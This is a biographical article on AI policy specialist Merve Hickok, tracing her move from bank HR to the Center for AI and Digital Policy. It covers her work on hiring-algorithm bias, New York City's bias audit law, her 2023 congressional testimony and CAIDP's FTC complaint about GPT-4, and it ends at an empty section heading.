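# Merve Hickok: Her Career from Human Resources to AI Policy

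## Human resources career and the founding of AIethicist.org

Merve Hickok is an AI policy specialist who spent the first part of her career in corporate sales and human resources. She is president and policy director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington-based non-profit that trains AI policy advocates and advises governments. That title appears on CAIDP's *Merve Hickok* page and, as of June 2026, on Lawfare's page of the same name. She also founded AIethicist.org, a website that collects AI principles, laws and research, and lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan.

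Hickok works in AI ethics and AI policy. AI ethics is the study and practice of judging how people ought to build and use AI systems, usually through voluntary principles. AI policy is the laws, rules and public decisions that govern those systems. She is concerned in both fields with algorithmic bias, which occurs when a system's data, design or use systematically disadvantages a group of people.

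Most of the public record of Hickok's early career consists of interviews with her and short biographies of the kind a speaker or employee supplies. These sources agree on the outline of her career but give very few dates.

### Marriott and Bank of America Merrill Lynch

Hickok holds a dual bachelor's degree in international relations and political science, according to her entry in Women in AI Ethics' interview collection *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024). Her biographies list two corporate employers, Marriott and Bank of America Merrill Lynch.

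TheBridge's *Merve Hickok* profile, a questionnaire she filled in for a network of people in technology and politics, gives her Marriott job as director of sales for the JW Marriott in Ankara, Turkey. The profile has no dates, so it does not show whether she worked at the hotel before the bank. It lists the bank first among her past jobs, which is weak evidence that the bank came later, since CVs often start with the most recent post.

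RegHorizon's *Merve Hickok* page describes a range of senior roles at the bank, from country HR manager to international lead on recruitment technologies, benchmarking and diversity recruitment. TheBridge gives her title in the last role more exactly, as vice president of HR for college diversity recruitment and HR technologies. So a good part of her work concerned students and graduates applying for their first jobs.

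Hickok told Women in AI Ethics that she became responsible for the bank's diversity recruitment and recruitment technologies in 2010. She led studies benchmarking the bank against its peers, worked with HR software vendors, and built partnerships with minority-student communities and specialised careers services across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She said the conversations she had in this work taught her how particular technologies and practices affected different groups of people.

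Hickok has said that she spent a decade at the bank. She probably joined some years before she took over its recruitment technology, because a decade counted from 2010 would have ended in 2020, and by 2021 she already had a job at a social enterprise in Nevada and half a dozen posts in AI ethics.

The sources differ on the length of her corporate career. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Merve Hickok* page says she held senior roles in Fortune 100 companies, the hundred largest American firms by revenue, for more than 15 years. In Fiddler's *Explainable AI Podcast*, an undated interview with a software company, she said she had worked for such firms in different countries for "almost twenty years". Both can be true, since the university counts only senior posts and she may have been counting all her corporate jobs.

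Sources also differ on how many countries her work covered. WeAreTheCity's *Merve Hickok* page mentions projects in more than 20 countries, while RegHorizon's page mentions more than 27. WeAreTheCity published the lower figure after she had left the bank, so later postings at the bank cannot explain the difference. Neither page names the countries, so the safest statement is that her work covered more than 20.

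### Nevada

Hickok lived for long periods in Istanbul and London, and at some point in Ann Arbor, Michigan, before spending time in Nevada. Her profiles do not say when she moved there. In Nevada she worked as a management analyst for High Sierra Industries, a social enterprise that focuses on learning systems for people with intellectual disabilities. DataEthics4All's 2021 page *Merve Hickok* gives her full title as business process and management analyst.

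According to WeAreTheCity, Hickok was in charge of information security for the whole organisation and of privacy and security under HIPAA, the American law that protects health data. She told TheBridge that she had about three face-to-face meetings a day, meeting each department in turn to discuss how to improve its processes and controls. She spent evenings and weekends researching AI and ethics. She kept the job after she moved back to Ann Arbor.

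This post was more modest than the one at the bank, but in it she worked daily with binding rules on personal data. When Fiddler's interviewer asked which industries most needed AI regulation, she drew on her experience in investment banking, hospitality and now disability services. She saw little difference in their need for rules or accountability.

By then she had also founded Lighthouse Career Consulting. The biographies that name the firm do not describe its clients or services. DataEthics4All mentions two of her qualifications that would suit a career consultancy: a senior certification from SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, and a career-coaching certificate from the NeuroLeadership Institute. A PeopleReign podcast page still introduced her as Lighthouse's founder after the White House published its blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Her current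 CAIDP and University of Michigan biographies do not mention the firm.

She also volunteered in Nevada, serving on the management committee of the Toiyabe chapter of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, and on the board of the Northern Nevada International Center. The center resettles refugees, helps victims of human trafficking and hosts foreign delegations for the US State Department, according to *Merve Hickok*, the witness biography that Congress published in March 2023. She was still on the center's board then.

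### From recruitment to AI ethics

Hickok has given two compatible accounts of why she changed field. The first, which she gave to Women in AI Ethics, concerns her motive. During a discussion about diversity and inclusion, participants had to reflect on which privileges they had or lacked and how their lives had differed as a result. As an immigrant and a woman of colour, Hickok could name times when she had had to work harder than others. The exercise also showed her how much she had taken for granted and made her more aware of "what I did not know and what I should have known".

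Hickok also credits her work in diversity recruitment and disability with shaping her views on AI bias and social justice. In recruitment, she saw the problems that disadvantaged students face, including bias, loss of privacy and poor access to resources. She told TheBridge that the disability work taught her "never to assume any ability or capacity".

Hickok had no technical training and at first found recruitment software intimidating because she thought this would be a problem. As she gained experience, she concluded that the work was mostly about asking critical questions, listening to the people affected and reducing harm. She later followed "the same playbook" with AI.

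Hickok makes her central argument about bias most fully in the Fiddler interview. She argues that human prejudice can enter at each point because people write the algorithms, supply the data and are the ones the algorithms are used on. A system trained on past data learns from past decisions, including the unfair ones. Its efficiency multiplies the harm because it applies the same pattern to far more cases than any one recruiter or loan officer could handle.

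Organisations often build systems on data that somebody else collected for another reason. Hickok said they then draw conclusions from the data they have instead of the data they ought to have. They also trust the output too much. In House of Ethics' *An interview with… Merve Hickok*, which followed the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law, she said that people treat data as objective truth and predictions as facts. In credit scoring, employment or predictive policing, this can create a loop in which a system rates someone poorly, the person loses an opportunity, and the loss becomes part of the record that counts against them next time.

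She does not conclude that organisations should give up AI. She thinks it can also expose bias, because it can lay out the logic of a decision and "put a mirror against you". Managers often rationalise a choice after making it, but a system's skewed result gives them something to examine and argue about. She told House of Ethics that some of the AI scandals had made visible the structural injustices that she and others had been discussing for years. She was also clear that AI would not fix discrimination by itself.

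A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and an employer that buys a closed product may see little more than a score. Hickok therefore argued for explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can follow and question. She drew a comparison from human resources. New employees don't make decisions alone on their first day. They explain how they read the data and reached a conclusion, their supervisors correct them, and they gain autonomy as they earn trust. Even then, people continue to question their decisions. She thought AI systems should have to earn trust in the same way, though she called explanation a crucial step and "not the answer".

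She also did not think companies would do all this unprompted. Her top worry in the Fiddler interview was the lack of regulation and accountability for AI, especially in the United States, where public agencies were buying automated decision systems without much scrutiny of how they worked. She told House of Ethics that ethics is "a voluntary governance", which limits what companies and even governments will commit to on their own, so she welcomed the European proposal. She also thought compliance with the law was too low a bar, because societies change and people need moral grounds for challenging the law itself. Her later move from AI ethics to AI policy at CAIDP follows quite naturally from this position.

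### AIethicist.org

AIethicist.org grew out of Hickok's own reading, as she tried to understand bias, the opacity of AI systems and how organisations turned principles into working frameworks. The field was new and publications were piling up. She told House of Ethics that she found it hard to distinguish objective work from promotional work, and that the many technical papers put off newcomers who did not know where to begin. So she curated a list for other people in the same position, whether they were academic researchers or simply curious.

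The launch date of AIethicist.org is uncertain. Hickok founded the site some time after she took on recruitment technology in 2010. In the House of Ethics interview, she said the frustration that led to it arose "years ago", which suggests she started it well before 2021. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *AI Principles* (2025), a guide for librarians that describes the site, leaves the field for its creation date blank.

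WeAreTheCity described the site as a global repository of AI principles, frameworks, national strategies, legislation, pledges, organisations and case studies, along with research on the justice system, the future of work and public disinformation. The list of principles includes international texts, such as those of the OECD, UNESCO and the G7, and the commitments of Google, IBM and Microsoft. A second list covers practical tools, and University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *AI Frameworks, Guidelines, Toolkits* (2025) highlights its material on auditing algorithms, reducing bias and buying AI systems. Hickok told TheBridge that she updated the site weekly, but by the time of the House of Ethics interview the updates were monthly.

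The site only partly addresses the problem that prompted it. Its *AI Frameworks, Guidelines, Toolkits* page is useful for finding material but much less useful for telling research from marketing. A saved copy shows a long, roughly alphabetical list of links, with no ratings and almost no commentary. Software from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft sits among academic papers, government guidance and a toolkit from the American Civil Liberties Union. Most entries name the publisher, so readers can see who is behind a tool. One entry, Google's search engine for datasets, has a note explaining that AIethicist.org does not suggest the datasets are free of bias. Otherwise, the only filter is Hickok's decision to include something.

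In 2019, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch launched a directory similar to Hickok's, and its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) reached 173 sets of guidelines. Only a few of them had any mechanism for oversight or enforcement, which supports Hickok's point about voluntary governance. AlgorithmWatch has since stopped maintaining its inventory, but librarians in Wisconsin were still recommending Hickok's in June 2025.

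Hickok chose "ethicist" over "ethics" for the name to draw attention to people. She told House of Ethics that AI systems have no values or moral compass of their own and are "artefacts of human decisions and interactions". The word also names a job, and she argued that organisations needed a dedicated ethicist for a transitional period to organise teams and bring about change faster and with more accountability. She insisted, though, that ethics remained everybody's responsibility. Her "moonshot dream" was that the role would become obsolete once ethical questions were second nature to everyone on a project.

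### First posts in the field

Hickok soon had other commitments alongside the website. ForHumanity's *Merve Hickok* page lists her as a fellow for HR and ethics at the organisation, which works on audits of AI systems. The same page places her in two working groups, 7008 and P2863, at the IEEE, an engineers' association, which were drafting standards and frameworks for the ethics of autonomous systems. By November 2021, GRC World Forums' *Merve Hickok* page also mentioned work with the International Electrotechnical Commission, and her 2023 witness biography adds OCEANIS, a forum on ethics in autonomous systems. These biographies list her as a member of the groups but don't describe what she contributed to any particular standard.

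She also taught AI ethics for the training provider RMDS Lab, advised AI Policy Exchange and served as a regional lead for the Women in AI Ethics network. Anna Danes, a consultant with degrees in communications and the humanities, recalled in the Women in AI Ethics volume that a few conversations with Hickok through the network's mentoring programme had helped her understand the field and find a place in it.

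Her main academic post of this period was a seat on the founding editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal. "Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community", an article in the journal's first volume, has 17 authors, including Hickok, according to researchr's *AI Ethics* index. In 2021 she was doing much of this while working at High Sierra, and DataEthics4All already listed her as a senior researcher at CAIDP.

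## Writing and testimony on automated hiring

In July 2020, Hickok published *Why was your job application rejected*, a two-part guide to what can go wrong with automated hiring tools, on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. These tools are software that advertises jobs to candidates or finds, ranks, screens or assesses them. She wrote the guide mainly for job applicants, and it follows the order of the recruitment process she knew from the bank. Most of the evidence comes from other people's research and reporting, and her own contribution is to show where in the process each problem arises.

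### Five stages of recruitment

Targeting comes first, when an employer decides who will see a job advert. Job boards and social networks group users by their online activity, and recruiters pick groups by criteria such as seniority, degree, age or gender. Recruiters can choose badly, and the software adds other problems. It learns from clicks, so a person who has mostly opened adverts for junior jobs sees fewer senior ones. It also saves a recruiter's old filters and suggests them again. The advertising platform then predicts who is likely to click and narrows the audience further. Hickok cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon researchers in which Google showed an advert for executive career coaching 1,852 times to a male group and 318 times to a female one. The advert was for a service rather than a vacancy, but platforms choose audiences for both in much the same way.

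In sourcing and matching, software compares candidates with the vacancy and ranks them. Much of the bias here comes from how people read the results. Hickok imagines a recruiter who sees a 95% match beside one name and 85% beside another, and never opens the second CV. If the page shows only the top ten, the eleventh candidate may get no attention.

The second part of the article begins with screening, in which software extracts details such as degrees and years of experience from a CV and checks them against the employer's criteria. Some vendors train their tools on text from the internet, which contains stereotypes. Others build a model of the ideal candidate from an employer's past staff. Drawing on her HR experience, Hickok points out that "cultural fit" often means people like us, that long service may only mean nobody else made an offer, and that a career gap may reflect a disability.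 Her main example is a tool Amazon built from ten years of CVs in a male-dominated industry. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon scrapped it. Deleting gender or race from the data does not solve the problem, because a postcode or college name can stand in for them.

Assessment tools use games, or analyse a candidate's face, voice and choice of words in a video interview. Hickok objects that the traits they measure may be unrelated to job performance, in which case even a full explanation of the score would mean little. The tools may also misread people with autism, people speaking a second language and women with darker skin. She cites a complaint that the privacy group EPIC made to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a video-interview company, but does not report a ruling.

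The last stage is the social background check. Software collects a candidate's posts and sorts the person into categories, although it is poor at judging tone or intent. Hickok cited research by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who predicted personality test scores from Facebook "likes". These checks can also reveal pregnancy or illness, which employers should not consider. She worried that the checks would make people stop speaking openly about public issues, and thought catching a handful of extreme cases did not justify that.

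Ana, an invented applicant, illustrates how the effects of each hiring stage accumulate. She is an accountant who once took a year off because of illness, and English is her second language. She wants to be a finance manager, but she has mostly clicked on junior jobs, so the platform never shows her the advert and she hears about it from a friend. The matching tool gives her 85%, which puts her tenth, at the bottom of the recruiter's first page. The screening tool, trained on staff with unbroken careers, deducts points for her missing year, but she narrowly passes. In the video interview, the software classifies her pauses as a lack of confidence. The background check then flags her posts about disability rights and reveals her illness. The employer hires someone else. Nobody at the company intended to reject her for having been ill, and she cannot tell which stage led to her rejection.

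### Human and algorithmic bias

The best argument for these tools is that human recruiters are biased too, and software is easier to test. Hickok cites some of the evidence for this in her own article. A meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues of 24 field experiments, covering more than 54,000 job applications, found no improvement in hiring rates for Black applicants over 25 years. She also cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who point out that a manager who doesn't fully understand his own decision cannot say what he would have done with an applicant of another race. With software, a tester can change the applicant's race and run the application again.

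In a statement to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023), Frida Polli, founder of the assessment company Pymetrics, said she saw no reason to think that human reviewers make hiring less biased. Polli had a commercial interest in automated hiring tools, though she was asking the city to audit more of them.

Hickok accepts that people are biased but argues, as in the Fiddler interview, that software inherits their bias and multiplies it. In *NYC Bias Audit Law* (2022), an article for the AI governance company Credo AI, she added that some tools might produce more biased decisions than people working alone. Her warning is plausible, but she gives no figures comparing the two.

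Her reply on testing is stronger. Applicants benefit from a tool being testable only if someone tests it and publishes the results. She cites a study of 18 assessment vendors that found little public information on whether their products worked. The Amazon case supports both sides, since the tool was biased and the company discovered this by examining it. If testability is the main advantage of software, that is a good reason to require testing, as New York City decided to do.

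### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Hickok said at the 2023 hearing that she had been involved with the law since its first draft in February 2020.

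She submitted her comments to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. In June 2022 she commented on the penalties for violations, which the department had included in *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022). She then commented on both drafts of the main rule, in October 2022 and January 2023. The department published the final version in April 2023 and began enforcing it on 5 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023).

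The bias audit in the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) is a fairly simple calculation. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward, and then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

In the department's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) go forward, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

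Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department's second example is a tool that scores "culture fit", a criterion Hickok had criticised, and its ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under other laws. City of New York (2025) lists this as one of the law's limitations.

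Hickok warned in August 2022 that audits could be reduced to a four-fifths check, which she called "a race to the bottom". She also objected that the audits did not cover age or disability, and that employers faced no consequences for ignoring a candidate's request for another selection process. The final rule states that employers do not have to provide another process.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, described another weakness at the hearing. Her team had found that Crystal, a personality-testing tool, often gave different results for the same CV depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. An impact ratio would not reveal this, because even a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group.

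Hickok's main requests had mixed results:

| What Hickok asked for | What the final rule does |
|---|---|
| Auditors independent of the vendor and the employer | Bars anyone who works for either or has a significant financial interest in them |
| Published selection rates and impact ratios for all groups | Requires both, but lets auditors omit the ratio for groups under 2% of the data |
| Coverage of any tool that supports a hiring decision | Covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions |
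| No technical definition of AI or machine learning | Keeps a definition, though a wider one than in the drafts |
| Separate audits for tools trained on one employer's data | Lets employers share an audit if they contribute their own data |
| Separate results for different types of job | Does not require them |
| Notice of the physical or mental abilities a tool tests | Does not add this to the notice |

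Other people made many of the same requests, so it is hard to say how much difference hers made. The department sided with her on auditor independence and against ADP, a payroll company that wanted to let firms use their own staff as auditors. It did not broaden the definition of a tool, although seven of the ten speakers at the hearing, including a council member who had voted for the law, said it was too narrow. By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned against "overly broad requirements" in its *Feedback Letter to NYC DCWP*.

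Hickok based her argument about coverage on her knowledge of how employers hire. They seldom write down how much weight they give each criterion, so a company that wants to avoid an audit can say the software was only one of several factors. She had little sympathy for complaints about the burden, because employers already had a duty not to discriminate and had been calculating impact ratios for decades. She said the law would be "born still" if the lobbying succeeded.

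The rule also does not address some of the problems she described in her 2020 article. It defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a job, which leaves out people who never saw the advert. It also requires each tool to be audited separately. If women have an impact ratio of 0.9 at each of three consecutive tools, every tool clears the four-fifths mark, but the women's overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below it.

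### Enforcement in New York

New York's law is still in force, but the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after auditing the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

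In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the comptroller's office said job applicants were often unaware that AI tools were screening them. Hickok had predicted in January 2023 that candidates without the law's protection would "never have a way to find out". She blamed the definitions, while the comptroller blamed enforcement. The two problems are probably connected, because when an employer has published no audit, the narrow definition makes it hard for an inspector to tell whether the company is breaking the law or exempt from it.

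The published audits have gaps too. In the department's first example, the auditor leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the reports employers have posted, found that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule once researchers allowed for such missing data.

### California

According to her University of Michigan biography, Hickok has also testified to California's civil rights office, but the biography gives no date or subject. She most likely testified about the state's work on automated decisions, which included an April 2021 hearing described in the California Department of Fair Employment and Housing's *DFEH Holds Civil Rights Hearing on Algorithms and Bias* (2021). Without her testimony, nobody can compare her requests with the rules California adopted.

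Those rules took effect on 1 October 2025. California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to AI and other automated systems. According to a March 2026 page by the law firm Setyan Law, employers are liable for discriminatory results even when they use another company's tool, and must keep extensive records. This liability goes further than New York's approach, which mainly requires employers to measure and publish results. The Chamber of Commerce had also objected to California's rules. Its *U S Chamber of Commerce Comments Employment Regulations* (2024) stressed the benefits of automated systems for small businesses, almost one in four of which had adopted AI.

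### Software that monitors workers

Hickok has made similar criticisms of "bossware", software that tracks employees' typing, emails, browsing and calls. University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok* (2022) summarises her comments to the Guardian and the Society for Human Resource Management, in which she said such software could misjudge what counts as work. If someone leaves the computer to train a colleague or take a call about a project, the software may record the time as idle. Webcam monitoring can also reveal a worker's family life or sexual identity to an employer. She said many companies "don't know what they don't know" when they bring in AI, and advised them to understand the software's limits before using it and to audit it for bias.

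She developed the subject with Nestor Maslej in *A policy primer and roadmap on AI worker surveillance* (2023), which covers office staff, manual workers and gig workers. *It’s Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, cites the paper when describing the range of data employers now collect, from location to biometrics.

*When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers*, a later report by the labour advocacy group NELP, says employers often use these tools without transparency or recourse for workers who have been wronged. ITIF's *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025) replies that critics treat all workplace technology as suspect and play down its use in preventing illness. That is a fair defence of some monitoring, but it does not address Hickok's complaint that productivity scores can be wrong about who is working.

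## From research director to president of CAIDP

Marc Rotenberg, an American privacy lawyer, founded CAIDP in 2020, the same year he left the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which he had co-founded in 1994 and led as executive director. According to the list of past cases in CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), he wrote the 2019 complaint about HireVue's video interviews that Hickok cited a year later in her guide for job applicants. By 2021 she was a senior researcher at CAIDP.

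### The clinic and the index

CAIDP relies heavily on the people it trains. Its AI Policy Clinic is a semester-long course whose participants also do research in teams. They take an exam and can earn a certificate in AI policy, and then an advanced one. CAIDP's *Research Group 2022 (spring)* lists the institutions or projects each research assistant followed and, for most of them, a region. One Georgetown law student covered the G7, the G20 and North America.

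More than 160 people from 61 countries took part in autumn 2023, about three in five of them from Africa or Asia, according to CAIDP's *Spring 2024 Research Group*. Some graduates stay on, including Christabel Randolph, a lawyer from Bangladesh who earned the advanced certificate, spoke for CAIDP at a public meeting of federal regulators in May 2023, and was its associate director by autumn 2024.

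The AI and Democratic Values Index is an annual review of national AI policies and practices, with a report on each country. The April 2023 edition covered 75 countries in more than a thousand pages. The reports compare each government's commitments with its conduct. The report on the United States, for example, credits the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, with publishing guidelines for companies that sell AI products, but criticises it for failing to act on complaints. CAIDP had a stake in that judgement because it had filed its own complaint with the FTC a week earlier.

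Hickok was research director when that edition came out, but she was not its chief editor. Karine Caunes held that post in 2023 and 2024, and Rotenberg co-edited the 2025 edition.

### Her titles

Hickok was research director by spring 2022 and was also chair by March 2023. People at CAIDP seem to have used these titles loosely. The biography she supplied to Congress that month has "Chair and Research Director" in its heading and "Senior Research Director" in its first sentence.

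Hickok became president between 30 March and 27 July 2023. On 30 March, CAIDP's *CAIDP Files Formal Complaint with FTC, Urging Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) still listed Rotenberg as president and general counsel. On 27 July, the Carnegie Council podcast *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* introduced Hickok as president and research director and Rotenberg as founder and executive director. CAIDP was already calling him executive director on 10 July, so if she became president when he gave up the post, the change had probably happened by then. CAIDP does not seem to have announced it.

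| Date | Hickok | Rotenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Research director | Not listed |
| March 2023 | Chair and research director | President and general counsel |
| July 2023 | President and research director | Executive director |
| Autumn 2023 | Research director | Executive director |
| Spring and autumn 2024 | President and research director | Executive director |
| Spring 2026 | President, policy director and policy group director | Executive director |

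CAIDP's staff list for autumn 2023 conflicts with the podcast. The list already has Rotenberg as executive director, so whoever compiled it probably left out Hickok's new title.

Her change from research director to policy director is also hard to date. CAIDP's *Fall 2024 Research Group* lists her as research director, and the AI, Data & Analytics Network's page for a June 2025 conference lists her as policy director. The Institute of Science & Policy's *Symposium 2024* also calls her policy director, but the write-up is undated and someone may have added the title later.

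CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* is the best guide to how she and Rotenberg divide the work. Hickok directs the policy group, which has teams for the European Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the G7 and G20, and the United Nations. Randolph coordinates a separate legal group that works on American law, and Grace Thomson directs the clinic. Rotenberg edits CAIDP's reference books and has usually been its spokesman on legal complaints. Hickok's area is therefore mainly international policy. An executive director normally runs a non-profit from day to day, but CAIDP's staff pages do not define either post, so it is unclear from the titles alone which of them makes the final decisions.

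### Testimony to Congress

On 8 March 2023, Hickok testified to the House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, at a hearing on whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". The House Oversight Committee identified her as the minority witness, meaning that the Democrats had chosen her. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, read an opening statement and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

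Hickok's answer was no. In her written statement, *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), she said the country lacked guardrails, laws, public education and expertise in government. She added that the problems she had seen in recruitment technology at the bank also arose in loans, mortgage valuations, tenant screening and health care.

She made several requests:

- Congress should pass a law to make algorithms more transparent and limit their bias.
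- It should hold more hearings, and invite people whom facial recognition had misidentified or whom biased systems had denied credit or work.
- The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, should start its long-delayed rulemaking on how those agencies use AI.
- The government should hire people from many disciplines who understand AI, and support research outside a handful of companies and universities.

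She also called Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency to assess AI "a good starting point". She asked Congress to hear from the technical experts who wanted an Algorithmic Safety Bureau, though some press coverage listed the bureau itself among her demands.

Hickok took care to appeal to both parties. She pointed out that Donald Trump's 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI and the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights contained much the same principles, including safety, transparency and respect for civil rights. She complained that neither administration had done enough to put its principles into practice. She argued that the United States spent more than any other country on research and public procurement, yet did not demand accountable algorithms from the companies and laboratories that received the money.

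She used one survey less carefully. She told the subcommittee that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, citing the Pew Research Center. The Pew passage in her own footnote shows that opinion was more divided, with 45% of adults equally concerned and excited.

The other witnesses were Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, and Scott Crowder of IBM. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that all four agreed that AI needed guardrails before it came into wide use. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Advances in AI* (2023), shows more disagreement than MeriTalk reported.

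Schmidt's priority was to beat China. He wanted American companies and scientists to invent the technology while lawmakers worked "on the edges where you have misuse", although he thought platforms should have to publish how their algorithms work. He predicted that Europe would lead in regulation "and, therefore, not lead in anything else". Hickok, by contrast, had argued in her written statement that Europe would probably set the rules for the whole industry by moving first.

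Mądry's position was closer to hers. He considered regulation a very important tool and did not want government to leave AI to the big technology companies. But he warned against rushing, and thought officials should begin by asking companies what their algorithms were for and how anyone would know whether they worked. Crowder recommended that companies govern themselves through a senior ethics official and an ethics board, as IBM had done. He also asked for more public money for quantum computing. Companies could have ignored all of his proposals, which was Hickok's usual objection to voluntary governance.

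Most of the questions went to Schmidt. Of the ten members who spoke in that part of the hearing, only Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, addressed his question to Hickok, asking what Congress could do about racial bias. She warned that agencies and companies would eventually connect their systems, so that one system's mistake became another's input. A person wrongly turned down for credit might then lose a flat or a job as well, and nobody could trace the original error. She had made this argument before about feedback loops within a single system. When Gomez asked whether it was too late for guardrails, she said it was not, and that CAIDP's law students had asked her the same question the week before.

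She had one other chance to speak, when Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, ran out of time and a Republican colleague let her answer anyway. Lynch and Schmidt had been discussing how to train more technical staff. Hickok said the government also needed lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and ethicists who understood AI.

CAIDP's account of the hearing suggests that the members shared her assessment, which is fair as far as the problem is concerned. Mace said in closing that she did not think the country was ready, and Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat, mentioned Hickok and Mądry when he called for federal guidelines. The members agreed much less about the solution, and Connolly said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid regulation. CAIDP repeated its request to the Office of Management and Budget the following month.

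CAIDP's list of its statements mistakenly dates the testimony to 8 March 2022. The official transcript and her written statement are both dated 2023.

Hickok has also testified before Detroit City Council. Her June 2025 conference biography and her current CAIDP biography both mention the testimony but don't give its date or subject.

### The complaint about OpenAI

Within two weeks of asking Congress for new laws, Hickok asked the FTC to use an existing one. On 20 March 2023 she and Rotenberg published an open letter about generative AI, particularly GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. They objected that such systems made things up and produced results nobody could replicate. OpenAI had also disclosed little about GPT-4's training data or how it had assessed the model. They wanted the FTC to "hit the pause button", and announced that CAIDP would file a complaint.

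CAIDP filed its 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), on 30 March. The complaint relies on the FTC's power to prohibit "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC had told companies that their AI products should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound, and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 was none of these. It quoted at length from the system card, a technical description of the model in which OpenAI itself warned of disinformation, weapons proliferation and cyberattacks. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had known about these dangers and had released the product without an independent assessment. It asked the FTC to investigate and to halt further commercial releases until safeguards were in place.

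Hickok's documented part in this was mostly advocacy. She signed the open letter with Rotenberg, and the two of them wrote to the FTC's commissioners on the day of the filing. In CAIDP's press release she said that she supported research, but that without safeguards there was "a serious risk to businesses, consumers, and public safety". It is unclear how much of the complaint she drafted. Its central demand resembles her earlier request to New York City that independent auditors test hiring tools, though the complaint applied the idea to a product that people could use for almost anything.

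The complaint's best evidence was a list of risks that OpenAI had published itself, an obvious weakness because it is hard to accuse a company of deceiving people about dangers it has described in public. CAIDP anticipated this objection in its press release by quoting recent FTC guidance that merely warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient". That guidance is good support for the claim that the product was unfair, but weaker support for the claim of deception. A halt would also have applied only to OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to continue. Hickok and Rotenberg had partly addressed this objection in their open letter by promising a separate petition for rules covering the whole generative AI industry.

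European consumer groups called for action at the same time. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023), David Meyer of Fortune described a coordinated pushback by civil society. Ursula Pachl, deputy head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also sat on CAIDP's board, so her support for the complaint was not independent.

Randolph told the FTC commissioners in May that CAIDP had not even received an acknowledgement. On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement listing investigations and legal proceedings in nine other countries, and within days newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether the company had broken consumer protection law by "putting personal reputations and data at risk", according to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It demanded OpenAI's advertisements, its public statements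 about the limits of its products, and any research on how well consumers understood them.

CAIDP presented the investigation as a response to its complaint and noted that the FTC's questions covered the same themes, such as bias, privacy and deception. This overlap does not prove that the complaint caused the investigation. Regulators abroad were already pursuing OpenAI, and the FTC had been publishing its own warnings about AI since 2020. The July supplement is especially unlikely to have prompted the investigation, since the FTC would have needed more than a few days to prepare such a detailed demand.

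Hickok and Rotenberg got the investigation they had asked for, and may have helped bring it about, but the FTC did not order the pause. In November 2023 CAIDP filed another 37 pages urging the FTC to finish the investigation and impose safeguards. OpenAI has continued to release new models.

### CAIDP under her presidency

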